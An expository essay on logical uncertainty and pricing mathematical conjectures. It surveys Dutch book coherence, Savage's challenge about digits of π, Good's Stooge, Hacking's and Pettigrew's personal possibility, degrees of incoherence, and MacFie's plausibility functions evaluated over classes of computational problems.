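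De Finetti did not want to condemn people for being uncertain about mathematics. In a passage that Corfield quotes, he wrote that people are always uncertain "even in the field of tautology", and one of his examples was the seventh or billionth decimal of π. It did not matter to him whether a question already had a fixed answer or whether somebody else knew it. His theorem doesn't contradict this, because it applies to any set of states. It requires certainty about π only if one also assumes that mathematical facts are the same in every state.

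### Savage's challenge

Savage accepted that addition and was troubled by the result. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking". He suspected the attempt would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it.

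For example, suppose that a ticket costs 3 dollars and pays 10 if some remote digit is odd, and that computing the digit would cost 50 dollars. A sensible person buys the ticket and doesn't compute. If her plausibility for "odd" is 0.5, she can also work out how much the computation would be worth to her. Half the time it would save her the 3 dollars, and otherwise she would buy the ticket anyway, so it is worth 1.50 dollars.

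The obvious way to judge whether a computation is worth the effort starts from a credence of 0.5 in "odd", which the theory rules out. A coherent agent's credence is already 0 or 1, so no computation can change her mind. Under the theory, she must therefore already have the answer, but the work of getting it has no value.

### A digit and a coin in a box

Nobody objects to a credence of 0.5 in heads after a coin has landed in a closed box, even though the result is already fixed. So the problem with the digit of π must come from some other difference between the two cases, not from the digit being already fixed.

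For the coin, we can spread our belief over a set of states, because we can describe two worlds that agree on everything anyone has seen so far, one with heads in the box and one with tails. We cannot do this for the sixth decimal of π. One way to compute π is to add up 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...), and a world in which that decimal was 3 would have to contain a mistake in elementary arithmetic somewhere in the sum. Perhaps someone could make sense of such a world, but classical probability does not allow for it.

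Learning the digit also differs from learning how the coin landed. A Bayesian learns by conditioning, which means discarding the states that her observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Opening the box rules out the state with tails, but computing the digit rules out nothing, because the digit of π is the same in every state. She does observe a computer screen with a 2 on it. However, a coherent agent was already certain of the digit, so she can only learn from the screen that the computer works. An ordinary person instead trusts the computer and learns the digit from it.

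A related puzzle is why mathematicians often find a calculation informative. In Claude Shannon's theory, the information in a signal depends on how uncertain the signal was, so a fixed calculation on known data can never add any. Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, answers that the mathematicians were uncertain about a conjecture, not about the data. A mathematician who checks a special case may go from 50 to 95 per cent confidence in the conjecture, even though the result followed from data she already had. The relative entropy, a standard measure of such a change, is about 0.71 bits.

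The amount can depend on which calculation she thinks of. For example, she might ask whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. As Asvin G. explains, each failed attempt to place the dominoes gives almost no evidence about whether some other arrangement would work. But a domino always covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Counting the colours therefore proves that the dominoes cannot cover the board. The count and the failed attempts are equally uninformative in Shannon's sense.

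Finally, a person gets no evidence about the coin by thinking about it, however long she does so. But while thinking about how to bet on a number such as 7614829, she may notice that 3 does not divide it, which changes the fair price, so we cannot clearly separate working out what she believes from coming to believe something else.

These differences matter to the formal theory, but they don't obviously make the person who bets on π less rational. Corfield observes that a bettor loses to anyone who knows more than she does, whether the subject is mathematics, physics or the date of the next election. The Gambler must know the sixth decimal to exploit a price of 0.10 on it, just as he must have looked in the box to exploit a price of 0.5 on the coin. The π bettor's loss counts as a Dutch book only because the theory's description of every state includes the Gambler's extra knowledge.

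### Good's Stooge

The statistician I. J. Good had a device that keeps coherence intact. He imagined a Statistician with an assistant, the "Stooge", who looks at the data and passes on only what the Statistician has told him to. The Stooge breaks the principle of total evidence, which is that one should use everything one knows, but the Statistician still reasons coherently about what she hears. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the device to π.

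Their Statistician knows that π begins with 3.14159 but not what comes next. She is about to bet on whether a random point in a circle will fall inside a square whose corners lie on the circle. For a circle of radius r, the square has area 2r² and the circle πr², so the probability is 2/π. With the digits she knows, she can work this out to only four places, 0.6366, so she cannot tell whether a ticket priced at 0.63662 is a good buy. Her ignorance of mathematics prevents her from knowing her own probability for an ordinary physical event.

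The Stooge now draws random points in a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin and checks whether they fall in the inscribed square, that is, whether both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. He tells the Statistician only how often the points land in "some region", whose share of the circle is an unknown number θ. Since she does not know that θ is 2/π, she can spread her belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1 without incoherence. After 10¹⁶ draws the observed share is 0.63661977236. By Bayes's rule, her probability that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then more than 0.999. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, so he can divide 2 by these limits and report, with a probability of at least 0.999, that π lies between about 3.1415920 and 3.1415930 and that its sixth decimal is 2.

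This is a very slow way to learn a digit of π. It would take almost four months at a billion draws per second, while a pocket calculator displays the digit at once. Its merit is that every step is standard Bayesian statistics. Scientists often use random sampling to estimate fixed quantities that are hard to calculate, and the Stooge gives one account of what they are doing when they assign probabilities to the answers.

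Seidenfeld and colleagues see the choice of θ as the weak point. The Statistician must hand over a question that leaves out exactly the mathematics she has failed to work out, and it isn't clear how she could specify that. The hidden fact also still matters, since the Stooge needs to know which square it is to check the points.

Before any points fall, an even spread over θ makes the ten possible values of the sixth decimal almost equally likely, which gives a sensible price of 0.10. There is no such natural parameter for "7614829 is prime". The Stooge could describe the number as a random draw from some collection, but the price would then depend on the collection. It would be about 6 per cent for all numbers of that size and about 24 per cent for those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The device works with any description the Statistician chooses, but it includes no rule for choosing one.

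### Coherence relative to what one has worked out

Ian Hacking gave a more direct answer to Savage in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published in the same volume of the same journal in 1967. He kept the Dutch book argument but counted a state as possible for a person until she knows that it is not. He used a strict sense of knowledge, in which she may know p, know that p implies q, and know that the inference from these to q is valid, and still not know q because she has never put them together. A state in which q is false is then still possible for her, and her prices must be coherent only over the states she does not know to be impossible.

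Pettigrew has developed this idea into a full theory. He begins by asking why it is irrational to choose an option that does worse than another in every state. If only the actual state mattered, every unlucky choice would be irrational, which nobody believes. The same problem arises if only some of the states that a person has not excluded matter, because she cannot tell that her choice is worse. But if another option is better in every state she has not excluded, she can tell, and choosing the worse one is irrational. De Finetti's theorem and that of Predd and colleagues hold for these "personally possible" states as they do for the usual ones.

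The requirements on a person's credences become stricter as she learns. In Pettigrew's example, she has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". If she hasn't looked at how the sentences are built, there are eight open states, one for each assignment of truth values, and any three credences are coherent. She may even be more confident of A than of "A or B". Once she sees what C is, she can rule out four of the eight states, and her credence in C must be at least as high as each of the other two and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, she can rule out one more state, and her credence in C must equal the sum.

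On this account, calculation and observation both remove open states. Sometimes the person learns that a sentence she already had a credence in is true, and she can condition on it as usual. At other times she excludes states directly, as when she noticed how C was built, which was not expressed by any sentence she had a credence in. Many arguments for conditioning don't cover this second case, because they rely on an average over all the open states, and her credences in A, B and C don't give each state its own probability. Pettigrew instead uses a Dutch book argument by David Lewis, which doesn't need such an average.

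Critics have worried that the standard becomes empty. Sinan Dogramaci argues that for any proposition, some person has not worked out enough to rule out its being false, so there is nothing she must be certain of. Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There is no proposition that everyone must be certain of, but each person must be certain of the propositions she has established herself. For example, he has proved (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times in his logic classes, so he would be irrational if a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it.

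Another worry is that the theory rewards laziness, since a person who never thinks excludes no states and so faces hardly any demands. Corfield considers someone who gives "91 is prime" a credence of 0.6. On Hacking's view, she may also be 0.6 confident that 7 × 13 = 91, provided she hasn't noticed the connection. Hacking's remedy is a separate rule, to maximise expected utility. Free information can't lower expected utility, so a person who could settle the matter by pressing a key should press it. Corfield likes having a separate rule for this. Logical omniscience would require a person to prove every theorem before betting, but not to look at her socks before betting on their colour, and it seems better to have one rule for both kinds of inquiry. The rule also leaves room for logical omniscience as an ideal, since an agent for whom all reasoning was free would continue until no logical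 doubt remained. Pettigrew agrees that logical omniscience is right for such an agent.

But applying the rule requires a starting plausibility, because whether an hour of arithmetic is worth the trouble depends on how likely it is to change the decision. Hacking's kind of coherence barely constrains that plausibility. For the hundred-digit number on the blackboard, both "prime" and "composite" are open, so any price from 0 to 1 for a bet on "prime" is coherent. Knowing that about one in 230 such numbers is prime doesn't exclude either state for this number, so the theory still doesn't make 1/230 a better price than 0.99.

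In 1983, Daniel Garber relaxed the usual theory less. He still required certainty about truths that depend only on "and", "or", "not" and "if", but dropped the requirement for everything else. He treated a statement such as "hypothesis H entails evidence E" as a single unanalysed sentence whose truth can be uncertain. He wanted to explain how Einstein could gain confidence in general relativity from Mercury's orbit, which Einstein already knew about. Jeffrey took up Garber's treatment in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* and called the problem one of "new explanation" of common knowledge.

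Suppose that Einstein is certain of E, the anomaly in the orbit, before he derives it from his theory H. The states he considers possible then differ only in whether H is true and whether H entails E. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.3 to H being true and entailing E, 0.2 to H being true but not entailing E, 0.1 to H being false but entailing E, and 0.4 to neither. His confidence in H is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. When he finds the derivation, he learns that H entails E. Ordinary conditioning represents this by keeping only the states with the entailment, which raises his confidence in H to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

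If the four probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, confidence in H still starts at 0.5, but the derivation lowers it to 0.25. Garber's construction therefore allows the derivation to support the theory but doesn't require it to. It also rules out doubts that seem quite reasonable. Pettigrew's logic student, who is unsure of Peirce's law until she has filled in the truth table, is still irrational under Garber's construction, because the law's only connective is "if".

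In the usual theory, logically equivalent sentences always get the same probability. In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed restricting the permitted steps of inference so that equivalent sentences can get different probabilities. For example, the permitted steps might include division by small primes but not by 271. "7614829 is composite" could then have a price of 0.76, even though it is a theorem of arithmetic just like 0 = 0. Adding division by 271 to the permitted steps would raise the price to 1. An advantage of Gaifman's proposal is that it ties coherence to a definite amount of reasoning, whereas Hacking lets each person determine what she has excluded. But the proposal still constrains only how prices relate to one another, so it supports a price of 0.76 no more than a price of 0.5.

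De Finetti's own theory offers another kind of relief, since a bettor needn't work out the logical relations among everything she bets on. If she has prices for tickets on A and B, she is committed to a price for any bundle of them, such as two of A and one of B, because she can add up the cost, but she isn't committed to a price for a ticket on "A and B". If A and B each cost 0.5, that ticket could coherently cost anything from 0 to 0.5, and she may decline to price it. The priced quantities must be closed under linear combinations, but they needn't be closed under "and" and "or". However, if she does price "the sixth decimal is 2", and that digit is 2 in every state, the price must still be 1.

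Seidenfeld and colleagues think that weakened logics of this sort fail to model real reasoners, because the gaps in a person's reasoning need not follow any rule about permitted steps. They exempt Hacking from this criticism, since he lets the person decide which states are open, but they ask what distinction remains between coherent and incoherent prices if she can do that. They also complain that none of these proposals includes a theory of decision. That seems fair to Garber and Gaifman but less so to Hacking, whose rule about expected utility is at least the beginning of such a theory.

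### Degrees of incoherence

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prefer to concede that doubt about mathematics is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. People already distinguish between degrees of incoherence. Someone who rounds her probabilities may be open to a Dutch book whether she rounds to two decimal places or ten, but few would call her equally irrational in both cases.

They first considered letting the Bookie name separate prices for buying and selling, with a gap in which she prefers not to bet. This is a well-established way to represent vague beliefs, but it doesn't help much with π. She can safely sell a ticket on the true digit only at 1 and buy a ticket on a false digit only at 0. Because she can't tell which digit is true, she can be sure of safety only by buying at 0 and selling at 1, and then she never bets.

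The size of a Dutch book is a poor measure of incoherence by itself, because the Gambler can double the Bookie's loss by doubling the stakes. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide the guaranteed loss by an "escrow", the sum that a cautious referee might ask a player to deposit before the game. The escrow for a single bet can be the most the player could lose on it, and for several bets it can be the sum of these amounts. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio of guaranteed loss to escrow that the Gambler can achieve.

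Their example has three horses, one of which must win, and a Bookie who will buy tickets on them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If she buys one of each, she pays 1.50 dollars and gets 1 dollar back, for a certain loss of 0.50. The most she could lose on the three bets separately is 1.50, so her rate of loss is 1/3. We can also divide by the Gambler's deposit. He could lose 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80 on the three bets, which also adds up to 1.50, so the rate is again 1/3. But he can do better by selling only the first two tickets. He receives 1.30 and pays out at most 1 dollar, for a certain gain of at least 0.30, and his deposit falls to 0.70. His rate of gain is then 3/7, or about 0.43.

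Neither deposit is useful for a single statement of arithmetic. A Bookie who sells "the sixth decimal is 2" for 0.10 is certain to lose 0.90, which is also the most she can lose, so her rate is 1. If she sells it for 0.99, she loses 0.01 out of a possible 0.01, and her rate is again 1. For such cases Seidenfeld and colleagues use a "neutral" escrow, which is the size of the stake. The rate for a single price P on a constant c is then |c − P|, the distance between the price and the true value. This gives 0.90 for the price of 0.10 and 0.01 for the price of 0.99.

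The 2019 work also explains how to reason well from incoherent prices. Suppose someone asks the Bookie with the three horses to price a new bet on the third horse against the first, which is cancelled if the second horse wins. If she applies the usual formula for conditional probability to her incoherent prices, she gets 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. By a theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, this price is within the range that leaves her rate of loss no higher than before, so Bayesian methods remain useful even to people whose prices are incoherent.

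They then return to the circle and the square, this time without a Stooge. The Statistician knows that θ is 2/π, so it is incoherent for her to spread her belief evenly over the values from 0 to 1. She does so anyway, and updates by Bayes's rule as the points fall. Her expected value for θ is 0.5 at first, and her neutral rate of incoherence is about 0.137. If 60 of the first 100 points land in the square, the expected value becomes 61/102, or about 0.598, and the rate drops to 0.039. As the number of points grows, the rate is practically certain to approach zero. This is the closest any of these replies comes to meeting Savage's challenge, because it describes someone who has an incoherent belief about a mathematical constant, knows it, and improves it by computation.

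However, the guarantee depends on random sampling, which most mathematical reasoning doesn't use. In the earlier example, a person tests 7614829 by dividing it by one prime after another. Because the number is composite, her neutral rate is her price for "it is prime", which rises with every failed division until she reaches 271. By this measure she becomes more incoherent at every step but the last, even though she reasons correctly throughout.

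The rate can't guide the choice of initial price either, because calculating it requires the answer. Suppose one person prices "the number on the blackboard is prime" at 1/230 and another, who has never heard of the prime number theorem, prices it at 0.5. If the number is composite, their rates are about 0.004 and 0.5. If it is prime, they are about 0.996 and 0.5, so the second person does better. The argument for 1/230 is that someone who used it every day for a new hundred-digit number would do far better in the long run than someone who always used 0.5.

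## The view that a plausibility function rates a whole class of questions

The case for pricing "it is prime" at 1/230 rests on using the same rule for many numbers. MacFie bases his theory on this. He judges the whole rule as good or bad, and the price of a single statement is just one of its outputs.

### The formal object

MacFie starts by fixing an encoding, a way to write every question as a finite string of 0s and 1s. For "is n prime?" we can write n in binary, so 91 becomes 1011011 and 97 becomes 1100001. The strings whose questions have the answer yes form a set Π, which is the decision problem. If {0,1}* stands for the set of all finite strings of bits, a plausibility function is any function

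p: {0,1}* → [0,1].

The value p(x) is the agent's price for a ticket that pays 1 if x belongs to Π.

The table gives three such functions for primality. The first is 1/2 for every number. The second uses only the size of the number and equals 1/ln n. The third is 0 if 2, 3 or 5 divides n, and otherwise 3.75/ln n, as in the licence-plate example. (It needs separate entries for the numbers up to 5. From there up to 42 the formula gives more than 1, so we replace it by 1, which is correct because every number in that range without a factor of 2, 3 or 5 is prime.)

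| n | Always 1/2 | Size only | Size and small divisors | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 97 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1000001 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1000003 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 7614829 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 7614830 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a plausibility function too, since 0 and 1 are permitted prices.

The definition doesn't require p to be a probability. p doesn't divide belief among possible states of the world, and its values need not add up to any particular total. The class contains no questions of the form "is n composite?". Those questions form a second decision problem, so an agent could price 1000003 at 0.27 in the first problem and 0.9 in the second without violating the definition. The class also has no string for "91 and 97 are both prime". MacFie keeps this simpler version, but mentions that one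 could instead define a function that takes a list of strings and returns a list of prices, which would let the price of one question depend on what else is on the list.

### Answers written into the program

For a single question, the best price is the truth value, which a very short program can print. If one program prints 1 and another prints 0, one of them gives the perfect price for Goldbach's conjecture with almost no computation, though nobody knows which. A limit on computing time therefore can't explain why 0.9 might be a sensible price for the conjecture. MacFie discusses only whole sets of questions because the answer to a single question can be hard-coded in this way.

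Finite classes have the same weakness, because a program can contain a table of all the answers. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011), perfect play in chess on the ordinary board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which is hopeless in practice but counts as polynomial time because the number is fixed. The theory of computation can describe the difficulty of chess only when the game is generalized to boards of every size, n by n.

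Aaronson wants to use infinite classes of questions to address the problem of logical omniscience. In a puzzle he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. It is hard to say whether such a person knows the factors. The puzzle becomes easier if we ask which families of questions she can answer quickly. She knows a fast method for multiplying any two numbers, but nobody knows a fast method for factoring every large number.

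But a short program can also hold the answers to an infinite class of questions. One such class asks, for each even N ≥ 4, "is every even number from 4 to N the sum of two primes?" If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a program that always prints 1 is right every time. If it is false, a program can be right every time just by comparing N with the first counterexample. Either way, some very fast program answers the whole class correctly, even though mathematicians are unsure about large N.

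Kosoy and Appel use a similar point to show that some classes have no best efficient estimate. One example is the question "is the digit of π in decimal place 10ᵏ odd?" for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A price of 0.5 for every k always has a squared error of 0.25. If one program always prints 1 and another always prints 0, one of them has zero error for each k, so at least one of them has an error 0.25 lower than that of 0.5 for infinitely many values of k. Kosoy and Appel call an efficient algorithm optimal only if no other efficient algorithm has an error lower by more than an amount that shrinks towards zero as k grows. By this standard 0.5 is not optimal, and neither is any other function unless its error shrinks towards zero. If no efficient algorithm can find these digits, the class has no optimal function.

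This seems unfair to the person who says 0.5, since neither constant program contains any information about π and nobody can tell in advance which one to follow. It happens because the class has only one question of each size. Suppose the question is instead whether digit number n of π is odd, with n drawn at random from all the numbers with k digits. If odd and even digits are about equally common, as everyone expects, a program that always prints 1 has an average squared error of about 0.5, which is worse than 0.25. A program could still store the answers for some values of n, but there are 9 × 10ᵏ⁻¹ numbers with k digits, so any fixed table covers a negligible share of them as k grows. A price of 0.5 for the digit in place 10¹⁰⁰ is therefore defensible when the question is rated as part of this larger class, but not the smaller one.

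Aaronson raises the choice of class as an objection to his own proposal. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a class of questions that people find hard for large numbers, but it also belongs to the class "is this number, which ends in 0, composite?", which anyone can answer. He suggests that what matters is whether the person knows a fast method for some class that includes the question and recognises that the question belongs to it.

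This example causes no trouble for a plausibility function, because it takes the number itself as input and can check the last digit whatever the class. This is an improvement on Good's Stooge, whose initial price depended on the collection that the Statistician chose to describe. On the class of all whole numbers, any property that the agent has time to compute can affect the price. The choice of class still matters in other cases, such as the digits of π, and is one source of disagreement about the plausibility of a particular conjecture.

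We can also still hard-code answers to individual questions in a large class. For example, we could add a line to the third function in the table so that it gives 0 for 7614829. The new function would be better on that question and the same on all others. But MacFie points out that an asymptotic comparison depends only on what happens as questions grow longer, so no finite set of questions can affect it. By that comparison, the two functions would be equally good, and so would another version that gave 7614829 a price of 0.9. MacFie accepts this, arguing that people generally use a rule of thumb consistently across many problems, so it makes sense to evaluate the rule even if one can't evaluate a single output.

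### Combining questions

In probability theory, anyone who can bet on A and on B can also bet on "A and B". MacFie argues that a decision problem needs no special structure to allow this. Every mathematical statement is equivalent to "true" or "false", so a class with at least one question for each answer contains an equivalent of every combination. For example, "91 and 97 are both prime" is false, so it is equivalent to "4 is prime".

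However, this substitution requires knowing that 91 is not prime, which the agent is unsure about. The substitute also has the wrong price. Someone who prices 91 at 0.83 and 97 at 0.82, and sees no connection between them, should price the combination at about 0.68, but she prices "4 is prime" at 0. If she had to give equivalent statements the same price, all her prices would be 0 or 1, and the theory would again require logical omniscience. The closure MacFie describes is therefore useful only to someone who already knows the answers.

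Some classes are closed in a more useful sense. A logical formula is *satisfiable* if we can make it true by choosing true or false for each of its letters. If we rename the letters in two formulas so that they have none in common, then join the formulas with "and", the result is satisfiable exactly when both originals are. A program can do this without knowing whether either original is satisfiable. Joining them with "or" works the same way. Nobody knows an efficient method for "not", which would have to turn each formula into one that is satisfiable exactly when the original isn't.

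MacFie can keep his conclusion without this argument, since even de Finetti let his bettor leave "A and B" without a price. But prices on a class that contains no combinations can't violate the laws about combinations, so they can't confirm those laws either.

### Which classes qualify

MacFie considers only decidable problems, which leaves out much of mathematics. A *first-order theory* consists of axioms and rules of proof in a language that can express "for every" and "there is". Most earlier work on deductive uncertainty assigned numbers to all the sentences of such a language. MacFie objects that betting makes no sense in an inconsistent logic, and that Gödel's two incompleteness theorems therefore make first-order logic problematic.

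Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. By the first theorem, the theory has sentences it can neither prove nor refute, so if proofs settle the bets, some tickets will never pay. By the second, the theory can't prove its own consistency, so the bettors can't use the theory itself to rule out that someone will prove both a statement and its negation, in which case both tickets would pay.

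The first difficulty is serious, but the second seems weaker. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't make a contradiction likely, and a mathematician can have good reasons to trust axioms that don't prove their own consistency. An algorithm can decide every sentence in the first-order theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. That theory therefore fits into MacFie's framework, so first-order language isn't the source of the trouble.

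A plausibility function can also rate many questions about undecidable theories. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts, Gödel considered whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given theory. This question is decidable, because a computer could check every string up to that length. For n = 1,000, it would have to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which would take longer than the universe will last. We can therefore price "Goldbach's conjecture has a proof of at most a million symbols" even if the conjecture turns out to be unprovable. But this bet pays only if a fairly short proof exists, so the prices for a conjecture and its negation can add up to less than 1, as they did for the tickets that paid only on proof.

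Some of Kosoy and Appel's results hold for arbitrary problems, including undecidable ones. They measure how far a number is from the truth, so a true answer must exist, but nobody has to be able to find it. The existence of a true answer is easier to accept for some questions than for others. Aaronson considers it an objective fact whether a given program ever stops, whatever axioms people adopt, but he isn't sure what it would mean for the continuum hypothesis to be true or false apart from a proof. On this view, we could score prices for the halting problem even though some bets on it would never be settled. Gödel's theorems are therefore a good reason not to bet on every sentence, but they don't give sufficient reason to deny that some plausibility functions for an undecidable class are better than others.

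### Better functions and feasible functions

MacFie writes q ≺ p if p is a strictly better function than q for the problem Π, regardless of how much computation either takes. At first he leaves open what "better" means. One strict definition would require p to be at least as close to the truth as q on every question and closer on at least one, but this ranks very few functions. In the table, the third function is closer to the truth than the second for 97 and 1000003 but further from it for 91 and 1000001, so neither is better by this definition.

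To rank plausibility functions, we have to let gains on some questions outweigh losses on others. Economists comparing policies face the same choice. A strict test requires that nobody be worse off, while the Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. MacFie cites the Kaldor–Hicks test as a relation that is useful even though it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. For plausibility functions, he uses an average over the questions that typically come up.

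The truth values are always the best choice if only quality matters, so MacFie sets a limit on resources and calls a function feasible if an algorithm can compute it within that limit. A rational choice is a feasible function p such that no feasible q is better. There may be more than one such function, or none.

The choice of limit is therefore very important. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a primality test that runs in polynomial time and is always correct. If we count everything in polynomial time as feasible, the best function for "is n prime?" gives 1 to every prime and 0 to every other number, which leaves no uncertainty to measure. The third function in the table makes sense only under a much tighter limit, such as a running time proportional to the number of digits, which is enough to look at the last digit and add up the digits.

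Someone limited to polynomial time can still be uncertain about a number's factors, because the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, according to Aaronson. Suppose we are given the product of two large primes and asked whether either prime ends in 7. If the product ends in 1, the last digits of the primes are 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. These cases are about equally common, and two of the four include a 7, so a fair price is about 0.5. If the product ends in 9, the last digits are 1 and 9, 9 and 1, 3 and 3, or 7 and 7, so a fair price is about 0.25. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that gives noticeably better prices.

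A proof that no such method exists would show that factoring can't be done in polynomial time. It would also settle a famous open conjecture, P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. MacFie allows for such cases by calling the best feasible function the rational choice even if nobody can yet identify it. His standard can therefore be definite without giving a bettor any practical advice.

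A fixed limit also only partly answers Savage, who wanted the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. Under a fixed limit, all computation is free up to a certain point and forbidden beyond it, so an agent may be expected to use all the available time even when only a dollar is at stake. MacFie mentions economic models that subtract the cost of computing from the reward or discount later rewards. He chooses a limit because it is simpler and because ordinary measures of utility don't combine well with asymptotic running times.

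MacFie's concern with efficiency is also why he rejects Solomonoff's theory of induction as a model of mathematical guesswork. The theory averages the predictions of all programs that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No algorithm can compute these weights exactly, and MacFie argues that a prior nobody can compute can't be the right trade-off between quality and efficiency. The theory might otherwise seem to suit George Pólya's patterns of plausible reasoning, one of which is that a statement becomes somewhat more credible when a similar statement does.

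His argument is even stronger for decidable classes, because an agent with enough computing power to apply Solomonoff's weights could work out the answers. Even without doing so, an agent who used the weights and saw the answers to "is n prime?" for enough small values of n would predict the later answers almost perfectly, because a short program produces the whole sequence. Solomonoff's theory describes someone who lacks data but has unlimited time to calculate, which is the opposite of the person looking at a number on a blackboard. Versions with a limit on computation exist, but MacFie considers them somewhat ad hoc.

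### Conditional plausibility

Since the best price depends on the available resources, MacFie writes p(x|S) for the plausibility of x given resources S. S could be a time limit, a class of problems the agent can solve, or an *oracle*, an imaginary device that immediately answers every question of a certain kind. For example, 1591 ends in 1, so the rule about last digits gives a price of 0.5 for the statement that one of its two prime factors ends in 7. With an oracle for factoring, the price is 1, because the factors are 37 and 43.

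A smaller change in resources can also move the price. In the next table, S limits which primes the agent has time to try as divisors. As long as no division succeeds, each prime r that she tries multiplies the price by r/(r − 1).

| Resources S | Price of "1000001 is prime" | Price of "1000003 is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the number only | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
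| Division by the 25 primes below 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Division by 101 as well | 0 | 0.61 |
| Division by all 168 primes below 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

The number 1000001 is 101 × 9901, so the 26th division succeeds. The other number has no divisor up to its square root, which proves that it is prime.

The notation resembles conditional probability, for which the formula is

P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A).

Barak points out in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* that frequentists and Bayesians both accept this formula and disagree only about what the symbols mean. The formula no longer applies when MacFie's S replaces A, because an hour of computing time is not an event with a probability, and "S and B" has no meaning.

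The agent learns something about one number when she observes that 7 does not divide 1000003, but getting the time to divide by 7 changes her prices for many numbers at once. If she could previously divide only by 2, 3 and 5, the price falls to 0 for multiples of 7 among the numbers still in doubt and rises by a sixth for the rest.

In this example the result agrees with ordinary conditioning. For numbers near a million, the price before she divides by 7 is about 0.271. Afterward, the price is 0 for the one in seven remaining numbers that are multiples of 7 and 0.317 for the rest, so the average is still about 0.271. The results agree because the prices come from counting numbers in the class, where a Bayesian would use a set of possible states. MacFie's definition doesn't require this agreement in general. When the resources change, one chooses the best feasible function again, and the new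 function may have no simple relation to the old one.

Bayesian conditioning, by contrast, is a single finite rule that covers every event. MacFie suggests that one could require something similar by allowing only plausibility functions that take a description of S as a second input. Trial division fits this pattern, since one program can take both the number and the largest divisor to try.

More resources can never make the best feasible function worse, because the old function is still available. However, they can move a single price away from the truth, as happened with 7614829.

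### Other technical meanings of plausibility

In Dempster–Shafer theory, a *belief function* gives each statement a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports it, and the numbers for a statement and its negation may add up to less than 1. That theory's *plausibility function* gives a statement 1 minus the belief in its negation, which measures how far the evidence leaves the statement open. If we treat the earlier prices of 12 cents for "there are no odd perfect numbers" and 3 cents for its negation as degrees of belief, the first statement has belief 0.12 and plausibility 0.97. Neither number is the mathematician's fair price of 0.90 for a ticket that pays if the statement is true.

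*Plausibility Measures* (Friedman and Halpern, 2013) generalises probability in another direction. A *plausibility measure* gives each set of possible worlds a value that need not be a number, and some values may not be comparable with each other. The only requirements are that the empty set has the lowest value, the set of all worlds has the highest, and every set is at least as plausible as any of its subsets.

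Friedman and Halpern note that Dempster–Shafer plausibility functions are a special case of their measures, but that the two notions otherwise share only the word "plausibility". MacFie's functions aren't a special case of these measures, because they apply to strings of bits, which have no subsets in the relevant sense. Friedman and Halpern also define a "conditional plausibility", but its condition is an event the agent has learned.

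Work on Cox's theorem assigns a plausibility to a statement given a premise, and starts from rules for combining statements. In *What is the plausibility of probability?*, Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) assume that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and make similar assumptions about "and" and "or". With some further conditions, they derive a slightly extended form of probability theory. MacFie's definition has no rules for "and", "or" and "not", so this derivation can't start from it.

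## Scoring a plausibility function on typical questions

A plausibility function gets a separate Brier score on every question. To compare functions, we need to combine each function's scores into a single number. Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, which here would be the function's highest penalty on any question in the class.

### The worst case

Suppose a function's Brier score is below 1/4 on every question. Its price is then less than 1/2 away from the truth value, so it is above 1/2 for every true statement and below 1/2 for every false one. Rounding the price to 0 or 1 would therefore answer every question correctly, with almost no extra computation. So if no feasible algorithm solves the problem, every feasible function has a Brier score of at least 1/4 on some question. The constant function 1/2 has a Brier score of exactly 1/4 on every question, so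 no feasible function has a better worst case. MacFie rejects worst-case scoring for this reason.

The standard also ranks always answering 1/2 above rules that are obviously more useful. For example, one rule gives 0 to every seven-digit number divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and 0.244 to the rest. The zeros cover about 73 per cent of all seven-digit numbers, and every one of them is correct. But the rule's penalty on a prime is (1 − 0.244)², or about 0.57, so its worst case is more than twice the 0.25 penalty for always answering 1/2.

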